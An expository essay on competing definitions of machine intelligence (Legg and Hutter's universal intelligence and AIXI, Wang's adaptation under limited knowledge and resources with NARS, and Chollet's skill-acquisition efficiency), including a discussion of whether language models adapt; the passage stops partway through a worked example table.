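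Like capability-based definitions, theirs measures results, however the agent gets them. It also has something in common with adaptation-based definitions, because the agent doesn't know beforehand which environment it is in and so can do well in many of them only by learning. Any reward it misses while learning lowers its score.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter use rewards because an examiner can't assume that a machine understands language. A trainer can't explain a task to a dog either, but can give it a treat when it does the right thing. The same method can set a machine almost any task.

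In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It then sees the result and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" earns an average of 0.5 a round. If the coins strongly favour heads, "two" is the better guess, and an intelligent agent would notice this after a few rounds and switch.

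Which agent has the higher total reward can depend on when counting stops. An agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round has about 90 after 100 rounds. Another that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1 a round has only 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a time limit by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early rewards matter. Agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, written V(π, μ), is a number from 0 to 1.

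### The formula

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every computable one, meaning any that a program could simulate, including those with an element of chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, which rewards agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward this too. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

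A sensible choice can still turn out badly, which is one reason to judge an agent over many environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers yes gets the note, except at the thirteenth, when the man shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player will have learned by then to answer yes every time and will be shot, but a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

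To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards,

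Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

The formula puts some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even obvious patterns. One that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards does better. One that also takes its last two moves into account does better still, since it can succeed in an environment that rewards it only for alternating between "up" and "down". Deep Blue ranks below the agent with the table. It would excel at chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so gets little weight, and Deep Blue would do badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. They thought we might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from our senses.

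### AIXI, the highest scorer

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and initially gives each one the weight 2^(−K). As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them best. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

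AIXI scores highest because it starts with the same weights as the formula, so it maximises what the formula measures. Similarly, a student who knew how likely each exam question was, and prepared perfectly for that mix, would have the highest expected mark. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence for the definition. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect the equations for AIXI.

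Other agents can still beat AIXI in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better on Earth. Google's self-driving system, for example, would drive a car better than AIXI, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

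### How the reference computer changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the weights in the formula also depend on it. In a world with only three environments, X, Y and Z, suppose specialist A earns the full reward in X and nothing elsewhere, while generalist B earns a moderate reward in all three.

| | X | Y | Z | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
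| A's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| B's reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | |
| Weights if the complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Weights if the complexities are 3, 2 and 1 bits | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5125 |

With complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, A leads by 0.5 to 0.475. Another reference computer might reverse the order of complexity, and B would then lead by 0.5125 to 0.125, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give a more realistic example. A reference computer that works like Lisp, a programming language built around lists, gives more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly. One that works like Prolog, a language built around logic, gives more weight to environments with logical rules.

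Switching reference computers changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, because one computer can run a program that imitates the other. A few bits hardly matter for a very long string, but complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference computer could change how agents rank against each other. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the computer was simple.

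Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference computer can drastically change how AIXI behaves. They start with any policy that a program could follow, such as always doing nothing, and construct a reference computer that makes AIXI assign a probability close to 1 to one particular environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent departs from it. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, and never discovers that departing would not be punished. Leike and Hutter call these starting weights a "dogmatic prior". If the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI will follow it and do worse than an agent that guesses at random.

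Judged by an ordinary reference computer, this dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure can also be chosen to give an unmodified AIXI a low score. Someone who knows AIXI's first action can give nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference computer. This is like choosing the complexities of X, Y and Z after seeing which agent did well in each.

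The proof shows that a universal intelligence score is meaningless until someone specifies the reference computer, and that the formula gives no reason to choose one over another. Hutter, who had helped devise the measure, concluded with Leike that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence". But they did not show that rankings differ much between the computers people would be likely to choose. Once the computer is fixed, every agent has a definite score, and an AIXI using the same computer has the highest. Even a dogmatic AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, though not of those it avoids. For pure prediction, where an agent's choices don't affect what happens next, changing the computer changes the number of errors only by a constant.

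The obvious solution is to allow only "natural" reference computers, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of natural. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt to weight computers by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the weights it needed don't exist. Another idea is to require that the chosen computer and a standard one can imitate each other with short programs. Someone would still have to choose the standard, and the requirement might not exclude the bad cases. Leike and Hutter's figures imply that a dogmatic computer needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, even if it keeps AIXI following a policy until the expected reward falls to 0.001. If the policy is simple, the ordinary computer can also imitate the dogmatic one with a short program.

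### Is simplicity the right weight?

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many equal weights can't have a finite total, but the weights needn't halve with every additional bit. Unequal weighting also means that the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that all problems count equally, don't apply.

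Because the weights fall so steeply, the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the total, according to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). Many simple environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so its score in them doesn't reflect its ability. An agent that did reasonably well on hard problems but poorly on simple ones would get a low score. Legg and Hutter have a good reason to favor simple environments, but it doesn't justify favoring them this much.

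### Computability, computing costs and goals

Since no program can calculate K for every environment, no one can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that they were proposing a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. No set of tests can check for every pattern, but if we defined randomness as passing a particular set, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good argument against defining intelligence as performance on a benchmark, since developers can train for it. But a test is still needed, because a score that nobody can estimate would be of no use in judging an actual system.

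An agent's score also doesn't depend on how much computation it uses, so an agent could score highly by looking up every response in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well the agent performs. They argue that if a rat had human-level abilities, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they say, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They do consider efficiency an important goal for engineers. The formula does reward an agent for learning from little experience.

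This reply works better for the size of a brain or computer than for the time it takes to act. In the formula, the environment waits until the agent has acted, so an agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in a second. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring time makes intelligence seem easier to build than it is, because a program could then try every possibility. Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher, objects more broadly to measuring software apart from the hardware and world through which it acts.

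Another objection is that the agent's goals come from outside, because the environment issues the rewards. People judge internally whether something is good or bad, as when they feel pain on touching something hot. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate model would separate the agent, the environment and a goal system that issues rewards. They don't let the agent control its own rewards, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. That justifies keeping the rewards out of the agent's control, but the formula still measures only how well an agent pursues the goals it has. It will seem incomplete to anyone who thinks intelligence includes choosing worthwhile goals, as a scientist does when picking a problem.

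### Turning the formula into a test

Legg and Veness estimate universal intelligence by testing agents in a sample of environments. They generate programs at random in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and use each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without the need to calculate K. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond. They run each remaining program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero. They call an agent's average reward its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient.

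They compared six types of agent, most of them in 10,000 sampled environments. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the random agent had the lowest score, and an agent that tracked only the average reward for each action had the second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns which actions pay off in which situations, scored higher. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run, scored highest, but it learned slowly and did not rank first in shorter trials. A test of this kind therefore must specify how much time the agents are given to learn.

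The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to the reference computer, such as using more symbols. That slightly eases the problem of bad reference computers, but they tried only one basic design and called it a single data point. The agents also finished in the order Legg and Veness expected. This shows that the approximation behaves sensibly, but it is weaker evidence that the score measures intelligence, because the order was judged against their own expectations.

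Hernández-Orallo had earlier helped develop the C-test, in which people give the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j, with each question rated by the complexity of its pattern. People's scores correlated highly with their IQ scores. But other researchers found that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, which suggested that letter series tested only part of intelligence.

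Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then designed an interactive "anytime" test, which the examiner can stop at any moment to get a rough score that becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test begins with very simple environments and allows perhaps a microsecond for each. The next environment is more complex if the agent succeeds and simpler if it fails. The time allowed keeps growing, so a slow agent eventually gets a chance to act. They compare the test to a random collection of video games in which the player moves on to harder games after succeeding at easy ones.

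They replace K with a computable measure that combines a program's length with its longest response time over a limited number of rounds. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent acting at random averages zero. They also exclude environments with dead ends, where nothing the agent does can change its reward. In one example, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid with two objects, Good and Evil, that follow repeating paths. Its reward is 1/(g + 1) − 1/(e + 1), where g and e are its distances from Good and Evil. If it is on Good's square and four squares from Evil, it gets 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

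An agent could cheat by acting at random until its average happened to be high and then stopping, so the score falls towards zero if the agent stays idle. Another version of the test ignores time. An agent that does badly on the timed version but well on the untimed one is probably slow but intelligent.

Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, examined whether prototype tests gave people and Q-learning scores that matched the expected difference in their intelligence. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning in experiments by Insa Cabrera and colleagues, and suspect that the environments had simple random patterns that suited algorithms better than people. The environments also had only three to nine states, so the result is weak evidence about the full measure. If it held in larger environments, the definition would do badly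 on Carnap's requirement of similarity to common use, since hardly anyone would consider Q-learning as intelligent as a person.

### A scale without a threshold

On this definition, AGI is a high position on a scale that has AIXI at the top. The formula sets no threshold for general intelligence. No one knows the average human score, which might seem a natural threshold, and it would depend on the choice of reference computer.

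A higher score doesn't always mean greater generality either. Specialist A could outscore generalist B because one environment carried more weight than the other two combined. Only a score near the maximum guarantees that an agent does well in most of the heavily weighted environments. The formula doesn't set a threshold, so anyone who wants one has to take it from elsewhere, as Legg later did for minimal AGI.

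## Intelligence as adaptation with limited knowledge and resources

Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient ...". Such a system knows too little and has too little time to work out the best answer, whereas AIXI considers every possible future before it acts. Being good at particular tasks is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet Wang's definition.

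The definition grew out of a contrast with ordinary computing. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer specifies the correct output for each valid input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and runs the algorithm on each case. This fails if nobody can say exactly what the output should be, if nobody knows an algorithm, or if the algorithm would take too long. Someone with a week to decide on a job offer faces all three difficulties. People handle such problems imperfectly but well enough to get by, and Wang thinks "intelligence" refers to this ability.

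### Finite, real-time and open

"Insufficient knowledge and resources" refers to three conditions, all of which apply to a country doctor. One is that the doctor is finite, with roughly constant speed and memory, and must decide how to use them because there is no time to reread the medical literature for every patient. Every physical machine is finite too, but Wang states the condition mainly because many theoretical models ignore it.

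The doctor also works in real time. New patients arrive while others are still waiting, and a correct diagnosis is worthless if it comes too late. The deadline need not be exact, because Wang treats the value of a solution as falling over time.

Finally, the doctor's work is open, meaning the next task can be about anything. A system may accept tasks only in a certain form, as a doctor who speaks only English does, but it can't refuse a task because no textbook covers it. It must also respond reasonably when new information contradicts its beliefs.

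These conditions are stricter than the "bounded rationality" of Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who studied how people decide with limited information and time, because limited resources may still be enough. A chess program with a tiny memory could play simple endgames perfectly if it accepted nothing harder, but an open system can't refuse harder problems. Still, the conditions describe a system's overall situation, so the doctor may know exactly what to do about a common cold. A system that solves a problem may also have lacked enough knowledge when it began working on it.

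### Doing the best one can

For Wang, adaptation means using past experience to predict the future and limited resources to meet unlimited demands. It happens within one system's lifetime and depends on that system's experience. He excludes evolution because variations in a species arise regardless of what its members have experienced, and selection comes afterwards.

The future may not resemble the past, so adapting can make things worse. Suppose the doctor has given one antibiotic to 50 patients with the same infection, and all recovered. The 51st patient gets the same drug but has a resistant strain and becomes sicker. The decision was still reasonable, given what the doctor knew. Wang uses the term relative rationality for making the best decision that the available knowledge and resources allow. He counts the attempt to adapt as intelligence, whatever its result. A doctor who kept prescribing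 the drug after ten failures in a row would not be adapting.

Legg and Hutter allow for bad luck by averaging an agent's rewards over many environments. Wang can excuse a single failure without averaging, but it is then harder to say what counts as adapting well. Suppose a drug fails to cure a patient on a Tuesday. One doctor might start testing for resistance, and another might stop seeing patients on Tuesdays. Both have changed their behaviour because of experience. We need a theory of how evidence supports a conclusion to say that only one learned the right lesson. Wang has such a theory, but it is not part of his one-sentence definition, so someone could accept the definition and reject the theory.

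On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. In a stable environment, fixed abilities are usually simpler and more efficient than learning. In a completely unpredictable environment, neither fixed abilities nor learning helps. Intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes, but slowly enough for experience to remain useful.

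Psychologists had similar ideas much earlier. Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, called intelligence "the most highly developed form of mental adaptation". Robert Sternberg, with Elena Grigorenko, wrote about dynamic testing, the method that Wang later recommended for machines. But psychologists did not agree on a definition. In 1986, Sternberg and a colleague reported the definitions of two dozen prominent psychologists, which all differed somewhat, according to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Wang explains that psychologists seldom mention limited knowledge and resources because they compare people with one another, and everyone has those limits. Rapaport complains that Wang pays little attention to psychological definitions, including Sternberg's. Wang quotes psychologists only briefly, to show that his definition is compatible with theirs.

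### NARS, a system built on the definition

Wang has been developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) for more than 30 years. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a technical report on version 2.2 from 1993 and a new edition of the book on its logic from 2025. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system treats every statement about the world as open to revision.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, explain how it works. Its memory is a network of concepts joined by statements, such as "a robin is a type of bird". Each statement carries two numbers. Frequency is the share of the evidence so far that supports the statement. Confidence compares the amount of evidence so far with the amount there would be after a fixed quantity of new evidence, k. If w⁺ out of w observations support a statement, then

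frequency = w⁺ / w and confidence = w / (w + k).

Let k be 1. If the system has observed ten birds and eight of them could fly, "birds can fly" has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After 100 birds, of which 80 could fly, the frequency is still 0.8 but the confidence is about 0.99. The confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the system's belief.

NARS combines statements that share a concept. It deduces from "robins are birds" and "birds can fly" that robins can fly. It can also conclude, with lower confidence, from "robins are birds" and "robins can fly" that birds can fly. When separate pieces of evidence bear on the same statement, the system merges them, which raises the statement's confidence and balances any contradictions.

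The system can't follow up every implication of its beliefs, so it works in small steps. It picks a concept, then a task and a belief connected with that concept, at random but favouring those with high priority. It draws one conclusion, adjusts the priorities and starts again. If someone asks the same question a month later, the system may reason differently and reach a different answer, because its memory and priorities have changed.

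NARS shows that the definition can guide an engineer's choices, which is part of what Carnap meant by fruitfulness. The system is much weaker evidence that following the definition leads to general intelligence. Projects with Cisco and with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have used NARS, but alongside other techniques. Wang, Liu and Dougherty acknowledged in 2018 that AGI research was still far from its goal and had no widely accepted theory.

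### The level of ability and its rate of change

Let S(t) be a system's problem-solving ability at time t, measured by some reasonable score. Wang, Liu and Dougherty argue that intelligence is closer to S′(t), the score's rate of change. Wang later used both quantities to distinguish four types of system.

| Type | Ability, S(t) | Rate of change, S′(t) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Constant | Zero | A sorting program |
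| Most machine learning | Rises towards a limit | Positive, then falls towards zero | A program trained once to recognise faces |
| Adaptation | Keeps rising | Roughly constant and positive | NARS, by design |
| Superintelligence | Rises faster and faster | Rising | None |

Wang includes superintelligence only as a theoretical possibility. He expects the rate to stay roughly constant in an adaptive system because how the system learns is mostly built in, while its knowledge and skills come from experience.

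Suppose system A always scores 80 on an exam, while system B scores 10 at first and gains 5 points a week. B draws level in week 14 and leads by 90 to 80 in week 16. Anyone who tested them only in week 14 would think them equally able, but S′, the rate of improvement, is 0 for A and 5 for B throughout. Wang would therefore call B more intelligent even in the first week, when A is far more useful.

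One argument for this view is that few people call a calculator intelligent, though it is skilled, and a calculator never improves. The other argument concerns IQ, which was originally a child's "mental age" divided by the child's actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Because children start with similar abilities, a higher IQ meant faster learning, but the same inference fails for computer systems.

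The IQ argument works less well for adults than for children. A 40-year-old whose test scores stopped rising 20 years ago has a rate of zero on that test. Wang could reply that the person is still learning in other ways, perhaps by starting a new job, so their total ability keeps growing. This is plausible, but no exam measures everything a person has learned. Old age is a harder case, because someone who forgets more than they learn has a negative S′, and we wouldn't say they have negative intelligence. The rate is better evidence of how well a system learns if the tester can separate new learning from the loss of old skills.

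### What the rate depends on

A rate of change also depends on how the tester scales the score. Suppose system C improves from 80% to 90% on an exam, and system D from 10% to 25%. D has gained more percentage points, 15 against 10. But C has halved its error rate, from 20% to 10%, while D has reduced its error rate by only a sixth, from 90% to 75%. Both calculations are reasonable measures of progress, and they rank the two systems differently. A ranking by current ability doesn't have this problem, since C's 90% beats D's 25% on any scale that keeps the scores in order.

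The choice of scale affects some of Wang's distinctions more than others. A sorting program has a zero rate of change on any scale. But a percentage scale has a maximum, so even an ideal adaptive system's score would eventually level off, as it does in ordinary machine learning. The contrast between these two types makes sense only for a measure of ability with no upper limit, which nobody has.

System B would reach the maximum score of 100 in week 18 and could gain no more points after that, even if it kept learning at the same pace. The tester could add harder questions, but would then need some reason to think that five points on the new exam represent as much learning as five points on the old one.

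B may have gained 5 points a week because it had excellent lessons, and A might have done the same with equal help. Wang does not count improvement from better training as an increase in intelligence, so a fair comparison has to control for what each system was taught. François Chollet's measure of intelligence is meant to do this by relating new skill to built-in knowledge and experience.

### The 2020 symposium

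The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's definition, together with his response, in *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). The 25 contributors included Wang, the three editors, and people with rival definitions, such as Legg and Chollet.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with scarcity is a key marker of intelligence, but think the definition may leave out some intelligent systems. A "resilient expert" has so much knowledge, and so many backup methods, that it rarely faces scarcity. Their example is a bee, which can navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and a record of its own movements. A "fragile genius" does something very difficult but copes badly with uncertainty, like a brilliant composer who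 can't reliably get food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin think most of us are fragile geniuses, since we would struggle to feed ourselves without our culture's knowledge and technology. They would give task success a slightly larger role in the definition.

The composer is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because no known procedure guarantees a good symphony. Composing is therefore work with insufficient knowledge, and a composer who learns from each piece is adapting, though in a narrow field. The resilient expert is a more serious problem. Wang's paper had explained that a system may have all it needs for some tasks, which could account for the bee. Crosby and Shevlin therefore imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain. If this expert no longer learned anything, it would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition, and many people would disagree with that. Wang's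 2022 paper suggests the reply that problem-solving and learning need separate measurements, and that the ability to solve problems is better called "skill" or "expertise". This doesn't settle how people should use the word "intelligence", but a tester who reports both measurements can describe the expert accurately.

Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition the most important one so far. An hour's walk through a city involves too many combinations of events for anyone to prepare a response to each, so an intelligent system has to work things out as it goes. But he finds "adaptation" too vague, since sand also adapts to the shape of a bucket. He would add that the system, or someone else, can place arbitrary constraints on how it adapts, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Wang's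 definition already excludes sand, because sand doesn't process information. Thórisson's addition is more useful for separating intelligence from evolution, because nobody can impose a constraint such as a deadline on evolution.

Rapaport doubts that computation and intelligence are as different as Wang suggests. AI researchers have long used heuristics, and a heuristic is an algorithm that solves a slightly different problem whose answer is good enough for the original. Wang accepts that NARS runs on algorithms but claims that it has no fixed algorithm for each type of problem, because it combines small steps differently in each case. Rapaport's objection therefore succeeds against any claim that intelligence is not computation at all. It does not undermine the more important distinction between following an algorithm at each step and having a fixed algorithm for each type of problem, since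 a program that does the first can still change its behavior with experience.

Rapaport also reports Daniel Schlegel's point that, without the word "capacity" in the definition, doing a task would seem to stop being intelligent once a system understood it so well that it no longer needed to adapt. A doctor who treats a familiar illness by routine, for example, can still adapt to an unfamiliar one.

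Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objects mainly to letting one narrow definition decide what counts as AI. He accepts Wang's as "a" definition but not "the" definition, because he thinks the field benefits from having many research goals and working definitions. Wang also says that no working definition is the correct one, so the two disagree less than it appears. The broad description Stone prefers has a different purpose, since it covers the whole field and a research team can't use it to decide what to build. Stone also finds Wang's definition inexact, a fair criticism of the one-sentence version, because a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to know what "adapt" and "insufficient" mean.

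Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, prefers a definition from John McCarthy, one of AI's founders. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, quotes it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton adds that having a goal depends partly on the observer, an idea that Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, connects with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A thermostat's owner may find it useful to say it is trying to keep the room warm, while someone repairing it thinks only about the mechanism. A simple thermostat could therefore have a goal on Sutton's account but would fail Wang's definition, because experience never changes how it works. Wang still needs some account of goals, since "doing the best one can" means nothing until we know what the system is trying to do.

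Legg and Wang disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include resource limits. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that adding them would be "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually consider trying every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem. The first argument proves little, because examiners have practical reasons for time limits. The second is stronger, but it will persuade only those who think that how a system reaches an answer matters. Wang thinks that Legg and Hutter have defined a different concept, and he does not call their definition wrong.

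### Does a language model with fixed parameters adapt?

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The parameters then usually stay fixed while people use the model. Wang describes computation as a process that returns to the same initial state after each run, and a model that starts every session fresh seems to fit that description.

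However, the model can learn from material in the current session without changing its stored parameters, which is called in-context learning. Suppose a travel agency invents a set of refund codes and explains them to the model with a few examples. The model may then label the next 20 emails correctly, although the codes were not in its training data.

Fixed parameters alone don't disqualify a model under Wang's definition, because NARS has fixed parts too. Its grammar, inference rules and control routines are mostly built in, while its beliefs and skills change. We could compare a model's parameters to those built-in parts and the text of a session to NARS's memory. The comparison is imperfect because the parameters also hold a lot of factual knowledge. If a fact goes out of date, a user can correct the model, but the old belief may return in the next session.

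The model's weakness is that its learning doesn't last. If its score on the refund codes rises from 0 to 95 on Monday and is back to 0 by Tuesday morning, S′ is positive during Monday's session but zero from Monday morning to Tuesday morning. A doctor who forgot every patient overnight would still adapt during the day, but we would hesitate to say they were gaining experience.

The harness can preserve some of the learning by saving notes and giving them to the model at the start of the next session. The model and its notes together then adapt from day to day, even if the model alone does not. Notes work best for things that people can put into words, such as refund codes. They are probably less useful for skills that take practice, such as riding a bicycle. As the notes accumulate, the system also has to choose which to reread, the kind of choice that Wang's finite condition requires.

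The systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025 were still weak at lasting learning, as were many that Burnell and colleagues described in 2026. Keeping notes might still be enough for a system to adapt. Wang looks for intelligence in the relationship between a system's experience and its behaviour, so it shouldn't matter whether the system stores what it learns in parameters or in a file. If a model with notes kept getting better at unfamiliar work for months, it would have a good claim to be adapting.

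Another approach is continual learning, in which the system keeps updating its parameters as new experience arrives. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. Crosby and Shevlin explain that when a neural network learns something new, its parameters may move away from the values its earlier skills depended on. A model that learned the refund codes this way might become worse at French. Crosby and Shevlin wrote in 2020 that research on continual learning was at an early stage, though they saw first steps towards testing systems under conditions like Wang's. Wang had argued in 2019 that deep learning has trouble learning in real time from data that arrives piece by piece. That objection applies more to updating parameters than to in-context learning, which can use new information as soon as it appears.

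A developer can also replace the model with a newer one. Engineers choose the new data and run the training, so if each release scores higher than the last, the scores show the progress of the company and its models together, even though a graph of them looks like steady adaptation. To find out whether a model adapts by itself, a tester has to use the same version throughout.

A fixed model therefore adapts in Wang's sense for as long as a session lasts, and one with good notes may adapt for longer. Whether it also works in real time depends on the harness, the software around it. A model that accepts a new request only after finishing the last one does not work in real time, but the harness could interrupt it, rank the waiting tasks and decide how long to spend on each.

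### Testing for change

To measure adaptation, a tester needs at least two tests with experience in between. The tester could invent a board game, test several systems before they know the rules, then give them all the same lessons and test them again. A third test, after a month of unrelated work, would show whether the learning had lasted. Repeating some older tasks at the same time would reveal any catastrophic forgetting. A model that started each session with no memory or notes from earlier ones might do very well on the second test and fall back to its original score on the third.

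If two systems in such an experiment both start at 20, and after the same lessons one reaches 50 and the other 70, the second has learned more on any scale that keeps the scores in order. Matching the starting scores therefore avoids the problem that arose with C and D, but it works only if the tester can find tasks equally unfamiliar to both systems.

Wang recommends comparing systems with each other before scoring them. Some pairs will have no clear winner, for example when one system learns languages faster and the other learns movements faster. If most comparisons are clear, he suggests defining a system's "IQ" as the percentage of other systems it beats. A system that beats eight out of ten rivals would have an IQ of 80. If ten better systems then appeared, its IQ would fall to 40, even if the system itself had not changed. Wang accepts that such a figure is temporary.

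He doesn't expect any single test to be decisive, because a robot whose senses are completely unlike ours may be highly intelligent yet very bad at solving human problems. Each test adds evidence, and varied tests add more than similar ones.

On this view, AGI does not require human-level results. Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that a system reaches the human level when its built-in way of learning resembles that of the human mind, even if it knows very different things. They expect an AGI without a human body or human experience to do worse than people at some tasks. A newly built one might have hardly any skills and would then meet neither OpenAI's definition nor that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Judging it fairly could take months of teaching. If it still did badly, the tester would have to find out whether it learned poorly or had received lessons that didn't suit its senses.

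## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. To account for differences in teaching, it divides what the system achieves by the help it had from built-in knowledge and experience.

### Buying skill

Chollet objects to judging intelligence by skill because enough built-in knowledge or training data can produce any level of skill, and the score then doesn't show how well the system copes with anything it wasn't prepared for. IBM's engineers wrote expert chess knowledge into Deep Blue, while OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. A person who reached the same standard at Dota 2 in a few years would have learned far more efficiently, but a match between the two would not show this.

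In an extreme case, a program that stores the answers to 1,000 exam questions gets full marks on those questions but can't answer a new one.

### The formula

Chollet's formula averages a system's results over a chosen set of tasks, which he calls the scope:

I = Avg_T [ ω × θ × Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | The system's intelligence over the scope |
| Avg_T | The average over all tasks T in the scope |
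| θ | The level of skill the system has to reach on the task |
| ω | A weight that puts skill at different tasks on one scale of value |
| Σ_C | The sum over every curriculum C (a course of practice and feedback) that brings the system to that level |
| p(C) | The probability that the system gets that curriculum |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond the practice and the built-in knowledge |
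| P | Priors, the share of the solution that the system has at the start |
| E | Experience, the share of the solution that practice supplies |

The last three are fractions of a solution, which Chollet measures with Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | x) is the number of further bits that someone who already has x would need. If B is the system's state before practice, and R is the shortest program that handles every practice case perfectly, then

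P = (H(S) − H(S | B)) / H(S) and GD = H(S | B, R) / H(S).

Chollet calculates E by adding up the missing bits that each new piece of data supplies during practice, then dividing the total by H(S). A lesson on an unrelated subject adds nothing to E, and neither does one that repeats what the system already knows. If the simplest method that solves the practice cases also works on the real task, GD is zero and so is the score. The program with the stored answers therefore gets no credit for an exam made up of the same 1,000 questions.

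Suppose programs A and B both learn a board game to the same standard, and the shortest program that plays at that standard is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 100 of those bits. A's only course is short and supplies another 300, while B's only course is long and supplies another 800. Suppose also that ω × θ is 1.

| | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a short course | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
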